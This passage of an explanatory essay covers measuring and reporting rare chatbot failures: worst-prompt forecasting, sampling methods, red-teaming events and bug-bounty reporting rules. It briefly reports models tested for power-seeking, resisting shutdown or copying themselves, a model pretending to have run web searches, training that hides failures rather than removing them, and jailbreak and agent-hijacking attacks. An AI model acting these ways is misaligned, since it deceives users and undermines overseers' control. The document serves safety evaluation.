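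The calculation can still settle a dispute about what the model can produce. If the model assigns a 12% probability to the decisive words of a harmful reply, about 12 in 100 new runs would contain them. The claim that the model never produces such a reply would then be false, even if the screenshot was fake.

Knowing the seed makes forgery much harder, because usually only one token is then possible at each point. Someone could try thousands of seeds until one produced the reply they wanted, but that reply would be a genuine output of the model, selected in the same way as a failure found by rerunning a prompt.

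## Estimating rare failures from repeated samples

Someone with a model's weights can calculate how likely one reply to one prompt was. But people send billions of different prompts, and the probability of failure varies between them. An average rate doesn't show how the failures are spread, as with the wrong answers in the Oumi audit and the copied articles in Exhibit J. The average is the same whether each of 1,000 prompts fails once in 1,000 runs or one prompt always fails and the other 999 never do. Rerunning a failed prompt ten times will almost certainly distinguish the two cases.

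In practice, most of a model's failures on a problem can come from versions that share one detail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, made about 100,000 versions of each of several school math problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, someone juggles 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. When the fraction was 2/7, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b repeatedly answered 12 instead of 24. That fraction appeared in about 82% of the model's failures on the problem. Kim, Gu and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated answers, which filters out random errors, so failures in single runs are probably less concentrated in this way.

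How much prompts vary also determines the best way to spend a limited number of runs. Suppose the failure probabilities have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ across prompts, and a tester runs $m$ randomly chosen prompts $r$ times each. The variance of the measured failure rate is

$$\frac{v}{m} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - v}{mr}$$

If all prompts have the same failure probability, $v$ is zero, and repeating an old prompt is as informative as trying a new one. If each prompt either always fails or never does, $v$ equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, the second term is zero, and repeats add no information. New prompts are therefore at least as good as repeats for estimating an average rate, which is why the number of works mattered more than the number of outputs in OpenAI's copyright test. Repeats are useful for showing how failures are distributed across prompts.

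### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use this variation to forecast failures that nobody has seen yet. Even a test with no failures may include prompts that might produce one if sampled again. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability of failure by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability that the model gives one particular answer. They then use the highest probabilities to predict how high the probability would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

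Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest failure probability is a rough estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$, and the tenth highest is a rough estimate of $Q(100)$. The highest among 100,000 prompts should be near $Q(100{,}000)$, but 1,000 test prompts are too few to measure it.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each failure probability $p$ into a score,

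$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which is about −3.03 for one in a billion, −2.63 for one in a million and 0.37 for one half. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line.

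The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least $10^{-9}$ and 1 in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. Going from −9 to −6 divides the exponent by 1.5, so the next three tenfold increases should give exponents of −4, −2.67 and −1.78.

| Share of prompts | Failure probability they reach | Basis |
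|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failures, but among a million prompts, the one most likely to fail would do so about once in 60 runs.

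Real scores are not guaranteed to follow such a line, so the method's accuracy has to be tested. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption partly by analogy with training, where a model's errors tend to fall along a similar line as developers use more computing power.

In one test, researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law, then asked the model the same multiple-choice questions under each prompt. In one question, the assistant chooses between analyzing data for a government agency's existing policies and creating new policies "from the ground up". Creating new policies counts as power-seeking. Other questions test whether the model would resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The failure probability is the chance that the model picks the undesirable option.

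Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The advantage was smaller on questions for which no test prompt had a failure probability above one half, where forecasts are most useful. The errors on those questions were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. A model's quiz answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do when it could gain real power.

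They made similar forecasts for requests for dangerous information. The straight-line forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. A forecast that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50 for the straight-line forecasts and 250 for the baseline.

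If 72% of forecasts were within tenfold and the average error across the full set was 50-fold, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. In most of these misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, since forecasts differed from actual probabilities by less than 0.02 on average. But the difference between one in a trillion and one in a hundred million matters to a developer with billions of users.

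Most of these tests used the probability of a fixed answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same failure. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. In some cases, the test set had no prompt that led to failure more than half the time, but the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

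### When the straight line fails

The line depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a very different forecast. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the typical error for the dangerous requests about fivefold.

A larger test may still lack the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) illustrates this with a program that has to cross a grid without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. A set of 1,920 layouts has about three of these, but a test of 96 usually has none. The highest scores in the smaller test then come from trap-free layouts, and extrapolating from them gives little information about what happens when there are traps.

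Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability, across a set of these messages, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse examples, a forecast made from 250 messages for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

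This looks inconsistent with the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported, but the prompts were different. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, random noise in the usual way of fitting the line tends to make forecasts too high, while leaving out a kind of prompt makes them too low. Jones and colleagues had a model write the prompts for each test from a common template. Real users' prompts are much more varied, so Jones and colleagues' error rates are probably optimistic for real use.

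Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On the grid, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did about as well. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that a model trained to lower its risk score may do so without becoming safer, for instance by moving the failure to a later part of its reply.

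Variation in failure probability between prompts also makes it unreliable to extrapolate how many prompts will have failed at least once after many runs. Suppose half the prompts have a failure probability of 1 in 10 and the other half 1 in 10,000. After 100 runs each, about 50.5% of prompts will have failed at least once. The share rises to only 55% after 1,000 runs, so it seems to have levelled off, but it reaches 82% after 10,000. If every prompt had the average probability of about 5%, over 99% would have failed within the first 100 runs.

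Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this slow rise in real data and traced it to the prompts with very small probabilities. Researchers had been predicting the rise by fitting a line to the results of early runs. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that those results are not independent of one another and may not yet show the long-run trend. They instead estimate the whole distribution of probabilities from the number of failures on each prompt, and do more runs on prompts where the outcome of interest has rarely or never occurred. Their predictions were at least as good as those of earlier methods in every comparison they made. Their method still assumes a shape for the distribution, and a few runs per prompt can't show whether that shape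 is right for the rarest failures.

### Measuring rare failures with fewer runs

Repeated sampling is impractical for measuring very rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that $n$ runs cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$ when both are far below $1/n$. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs.

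Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by testing failure-prone cases more often and then correcting for it. If a tester uses the fraction 2/7 ten times as often as it would normally appear, each failure with 2/7 counts as a tenth of a failure. Kim and colleagues' method, which learns during testing which numbers cause failures, needed up to 156 times fewer runs than testing all versions of the prompt equally.

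Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the idea to the model instead of the prompt. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it fails more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered model. They tested the method on questions that invite flattery or invented facts. With the same number of runs, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling, and its advantage was greatest for rarer failures. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling across their tests. These estimates could replace the fixed answers in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, but only someone with access to the model's weights can make them.

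*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use because it needs only prompts and answers. It estimates how often a model produces an extremely long answer by starting with random prompts, keeping those with the longest answers, making variations on them and repeating. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, the remaining prompts represent about 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution. Eshra and colleagues could estimate the probability of such answers with as few as 200 evaluations, and they tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the results are not rates in real use.

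### How many repeats a safety test needs

Safety benchmarks usually take one answer per prompt, often at temperature zero, according to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that several models seemed never to fail on a large majority of prompts when given each prompt three times at temperature zero, but that further repeats of the same prompts revealed failures.

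In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 requests they should refuse, at four temperatures with five seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when combining temperatures.

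A few samples are enough to learn what a model usually does with a request, but ruling out a rare failure takes more. If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100, its usual behavior is to refuse, but ten samples would miss the failure about 90% of the time.

| Question about a prompt or set of prompts | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|
| What does the model usually do with this prompt? | 1 to 10 (Larsen) |
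| Does this prompt fail less than 1 time in 100? | 300, if none fails |
| What is a failure rate near 1 in 100,000, to within about 10%? | 10 million (Kim and colleagues) |

Repeating a prompt thousands of times also makes grading errors matter more. Angell and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 requests that it should refuse. At temperature zero, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Another model graded the answers, and if it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once. The same grader found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B, so its false positive rate may be much lower than 1 in 10,000. Still, people should read the flagged answers before anyone reports that a prompt "can fail". Larsen's results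 have the same weakness, because the two models that graded them agreed on only 89.1% of answers.

### From test prompts to real use

A measured failure rate applies only to the prompts in the test, however many runs the tester makes. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws a comparison with a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a model can fail on thousands of prompts and still be reliable for people who never send them.

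Developers can get closer to real use by testing with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared the rates with those after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2.

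Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That suggests the prompts people send did not change much between these releases, although they might when a new model has very different abilities. On average, the method was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was most useful when a rate changed substantially.

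Sampling random conversations is a poor way to find the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million, and the chance is about 10%. Extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues is meant to forecast such failures, but they tested their worst-prompt forecasts only up to 90,000 prompts, and nobody has checked such a forecast against billions of real prompts.

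### "It happened once"

When a company responds to a screenshot by saying the failure happened once, it may be right that the failure is rare for each user. Suppose people send a chatbot a billion prompts a day, and each prompt has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a certain failure. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day for 50 years has only about a 0.4% chance of ever seeing it, but there will be about ten failures a day across all users.

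Prompts differ, so the general formula for the chance of at least one failure among $n$ uses is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the failure probability of the prompt in use $i$. Jones and colleagues, who call this the aggregate risk, found that it can be high even when no single prompt is likely to fail. Ten failures a day among a billion answers would be a very good record for advice about a car wash, but not for advice that could kill someone.

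The reply may also be wrong about the prompt itself, which the company can check by running it again with the same hidden context. If it fails in eight of ten new runs, the failure happened "once" only because one person sent the prompt, and most others who send it will get the same result. If all ten runs are clean, the prompt probably fails less than a quarter of the time, but millions of other prompts may carry the same small risk. To find out, the company would also need to test a broad sample of other prompts.

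## Proposals for reporting a single failure

A company can rerun a failed prompt only if it knows its exact wording, the model that answered and the hidden context. A screenshot rarely contains all of this, so several groups have tried to define what a person who sees a failure should record and where to send it.

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and built an open-source system that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The project follows a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. FLARE-AI covers any "flaw", defined as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A dangerous answer from a chatbot can therefore count even if nobody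 attacked the system and the answer has not yet hurt anyone.

### Fields that help to check a screenshot

A FLARE-AI report has six core required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Most of the information that would help check a screenshot is optional.

| Field | Required? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
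| Time | Yes | Whether the output is genuine, by helping the developer find it |
| System | Yes | Which setup produced the output |
| Description | Yes | Whether anything is missing, if it covers earlier messages |
| Session identifier | No | Whether the output is genuine and complete |
| Evidence files | No | Whether anything is missing, if they contain the whole conversation |
| Steps to reproduce | No | Whether the failure recurs |
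| Statistical measures | No | How often the failure occurs |

The remaining fields mostly help the recipient decide who should handle the report. A report with only the required fields filled in may contain little more than a screenshot with a date and a model name.

The session identifier is the most useful addition because it points to the developer's own log, which a user cannot alter by editing a page in a browser or cropping an image. But only the developer can look it up. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for an easier method than having reporters type in the identifier, such as an automatically generated link.

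Developers also wanted more detail about the system. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. This is inadequate because results can depend heavily on the system prompt, as Jo's car-wash results did.

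The failure's frequency gets the least attention. In a sample report about an attack that extracted part of several OpenAI models, Longpre and colleagues describe the problem's prevalence as "uncommon", which could mean one attempt in ten or one in ten thousand. Giving the number of attempts and the number that failed would be more informative and take no longer.

Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had already found, and their feedback led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

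### Where software bug reports stop working

The idea of a standard report comes from computer security. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* describes what the company's security center wanted from people who found an ordinary vulnerability: the affected component and its version, the environment it ran in, and the output from a successful reproduction. For Windows, the description of the environment included the exact build. The output could be a screenshot. (Since October 20, 2026, Microsoft has judged new reports by a different set of requirements.)

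A screenshot is acceptable in a software bug report because the reader can try to reproduce the failure instead of trusting the screenshot. If a certain file crashes a certain build of Windows, an engineer can open the file on that build and see the crash. Some bugs are intermittent, but engineers can at least install the same version and keep trying.

With a hosted chatbot, repeating the steps that led to a failure can produce a good answer, and setting a seed rarely prevents this because large providers promise at most approximate repeatability. Longpre and colleagues add that users often cannot see which version they are using. It is also less clear when a failure has been fixed. If an update reduces a failure from 1 run in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the improvement is large, but the old screenshot still shows something the new model can do.

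AI Village, a group that runs events at the DEF CON hacking conference, concluded that reports of language model failures need datasets. When it announced its 2024 event, it warned that any single bad output "can be dismissed as statistically irrelevant", since nobody expects a model to be right every time. Participants would instead have to show a tendency toward bad behavior across a representative set of prompts.

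*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day exercise in which 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A panel judged whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model's documentation. It paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

The organizers logged every prompt and every output, so participants could not hide their unsuccessful attempts. Spot checks of the logs found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The logs are a big advantage over a screenshot, but participants still chose the prompts, so their success rates do not apply to ordinary use.

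At first the panel rejected reports of single failures, which frustrated participants. On the first day it introduced a $50 payment for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then submitted so many single jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that the panel stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. One security engineer who began with single examples learned to build larger demonstrations and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues recommend looking mainly for systematic flaws while still rewarding single examples, within limits.

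The trial also showed how easily people can misidentify the system they are testing. OLMo ran with a separate safety filter called WildGuard. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the two were connected in a more permissive way than expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see this setting, so some of their reports were evidence about how the organizers had connected the two programs as well as about OLMo.

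### What developers asked for in 2026

Many companies offer no way to report a bad answer. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Where policies addressed such problems, they put jailbreaks in scope 27% of the time, harmful output 45% and hallucinations (invented facts) 17%.

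Three large developers differ in what they request:

- In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public program that pays for reports of safety problems. One category covers text planted by an attacker that takes over a user's AI agent, for example to leak private data. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI does not set this threshold for the program's other categories. It excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only make the model rude.
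- Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks for the conversation's identifier, which a user gets by typing "/id" in the chat. The vulnerability must be reproducible on the latest version. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the usual payment, so a $30,000 award becomes $3,000.
- Anthropic pays nothing for a report that is not detailed enough to reproduce the issue. Its bug bounty, in a policy dated May 2026, excludes harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucinations. People can email the company about these, with enough detail for it to replicate them.

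Microsoft also excludes bad content from its Copilot bounty, but accepts reports of it through the same portal under the label "AI derived harm". For a separate event in early 2026, Microsoft asked researchers to click the thumbs-down button under the answer, submit the identifier there too, and explain how they expected the system to behave. That explanation is useful because people can agree on what a model wrote and still disagree about whether it was a failure.

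Anthropic does not ask in its policy how many times the reporter tried, and neither does Microsoft on its program pages. OpenAI's threshold implies a count but does not set a minimum number of attempts. Five successes in ten attempts would meet it, although the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 19% to 81%.

Anthropic rewards only the first of several duplicate reports, and only if it can reproduce the issue. This makes sense for a fault that is either present or absent. For a random failure, a second report from an unconnected user is a further observation, so discarding it loses information. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software to detect them. Such software could group and count the reports, but the count would not give a failure rate because people rarely report good answers.

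### Rare failures and the demand for repeats

Requiring a failure to recur when the prompt is rerun can exclude the failures that matter most. A developer that runs each reported prompt ten times might accept the report if the failure appears at least once, or only if it appears at least five times.

| Failure probability | At least 1 failure in 10 runs | At least 5 failures in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
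| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | About 1 in 40 million |

The stricter rule would reject more than a third of reports about prompts that fail exactly half the time, and nearly every report about rarer failures. But attackers can send more messages at almost no cost, so their method does not need to be reliable. If an attack works on 1 agent in 100 and the attacker reaches 100,000 agents, about 1,000 will obey.

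Developers can reply that they have to set priorities. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and their panel sent most submissions back at the first stage. A repeatability threshold eliminates flukes with little effort, and a company may reasonably refuse to pay for every odd answer someone gets after hundreds of attempts.

That is a good argument for using repeatability to decide how much to pay for a minor problem, but not for ignoring a serious one. If a chatbot encourages someone to kill themselves, the report is an existence claim, and a matching entry in the session log proves it without any repeats. The developer can then estimate the rate itself. This may take thousands of runs, which is a lot to ask of a user but easy for a company with its own servers.

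Nobody should expect a distressed person to send the prompt again. Vidhay Reddy saw Gemini's message only once, but his report was valuable because he shared the whole conversation.

### Privacy, effort and access to the record

Complete reports reveal more about the people who make them. A conversation that ends in a dangerous answer about medicine may begin with the user's diagnosis. If the user removes the diagnosis before publishing the conversation, readers may no longer be able to judge the answer.

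Longpre and colleagues reduce this problem by letting people create and download a report without storing it on FLARE-AI's server. Users choose who receives the report, and FLARE-AI is designed to send developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports. Even keeping evidence can be illegal when it contains sexual images of children, so FLARE-AI blocks such reports and directs the user to the appropriate authorities.

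Sending the full conversation only to the developer protects privacy, but the public must then rely on the company whose product failed. A neutral organization could compare the user's copy with the developer's log and publish only whether they match. CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, already does related work by coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities between researchers and companies.

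Long forms also discourage people. The surveyed systems have between 7 and 53 fields. The experts who submit reports wanted fewer questions, while those who receive them wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI has a short set of required fields and up to 30 fields in all, some of which appear only when relevant.

A better solution is for the product to fill in most of the report. The developer already knows the time, the model version, the settings and the hidden context. A button under each answer could attach these to the report, like the share button a forum user wanted for GPT-3 in 2020. The user would only need to add what was wrong and how many times they had tried the prompt.

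Laws that require incident reports do not necessarily give outsiders access to the logs. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which concerns high-risk systems, as one of the first such requirements. A developer can report an incident to a regulator without showing the log to the person who posted the screenshot. Users can often export their own chats, but other people, such as the news publishers, have needed a court order to obtain OpenAI's logs. FLARE-AI does not change who can see the logs, and its reports are not formatted for regulators.

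### Screenshots in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI, judges reports by a different standard. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, advise editors, where possible, not to base a record on a screenshot or repost "with no recoverable provenance". Editors may use a firsthand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it, but court filings, official reports and independent journalism are preferable.

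A genuine screenshot may still not qualify as an incident, which requires harm or a near miss. Atherton and McGregor write that an incorrect answer nobody relied on is usually an "issue", the database's term for a potential harm that has not yet happened or come to light. By that rule, the advice to put glue on pizza would probably be an issue unless somebody followed it. The archive nevertheless files The New York Times article about the glue under a 2024 incident, which predates the current edition of the guide. Readers who check the stored copy of the article will find the correction about the faked Golden Gate Bridge answer.

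The database's editors accept a single event with a documented harm, so the database can preserve rare failures that a bounty program would reject as unrepeatable. The editors do not rule on whether every claim is true. If people dispute whether something is authentic, the editors attribute the claim with words such as "reportedly". The number of incidents involving a product is therefore neither a count of proven failures nor a failure rate.

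### A screenshot rewritten as a report

Suppose someone posts a screenshot in which a chatbot says that cooked rice left out overnight is fine to eat. This is bad advice because bacteria in the rice can produce toxins that survive reheating. The table shows how that person could report the failure. The case and its numbers are invented.

| Item | Screenshot | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Missing | October 14, 2026, 19:42 UTC |
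| Product | Recognizable from its design | Android app, free account, in Canada |
| Model version | Missing | App shows only "Standard"; exact version unknown |
| Conversation | One question and one answer | All eight messages, with the conversation identifier |
| Hidden context | Missing | Saved instruction to answer in one sentence; memory turned off |
| Expected behavior | Implied | A warning that the rice may be unsafe |
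| Earlier attempts | Missing | Two, both attached; both gave the warning |
| Repeats | None | 40 new answers to the same last message, a number fixed in advance |
| Failures among the repeats | Unknown | 3 |

The identifier lets the developer confirm that its product gave the answer and look up the model version. The answer would have been reasonable if the user had said the rice was in a refrigerator, and the full conversation shows that the user had not said this.

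Three failures in 40 repeats gives an estimated failure probability of 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 20%. The first three answers should be left out because the user stopped sampling when the bad one appeared. The estimate applies only to this question, in this conversation and with these settings.

The saved instruction might be responsible, since a one-sentence answer leaves little room for a warning. If the user turned it off, generated another 40 answers and saw no failures, that would be weak evidence that the instruction was the cause. Even if it made no difference, all three failures would fall in the same group of 40 about a quarter of the time. The developer would need more runs to tell whether the instruction matters.

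If all 40 original repeats had been good, the report would still be worth sending. The developer could confirm from its log that the bad answer had occurred, and 40 good answers would be compatible with a failure probability of up to about 7%.
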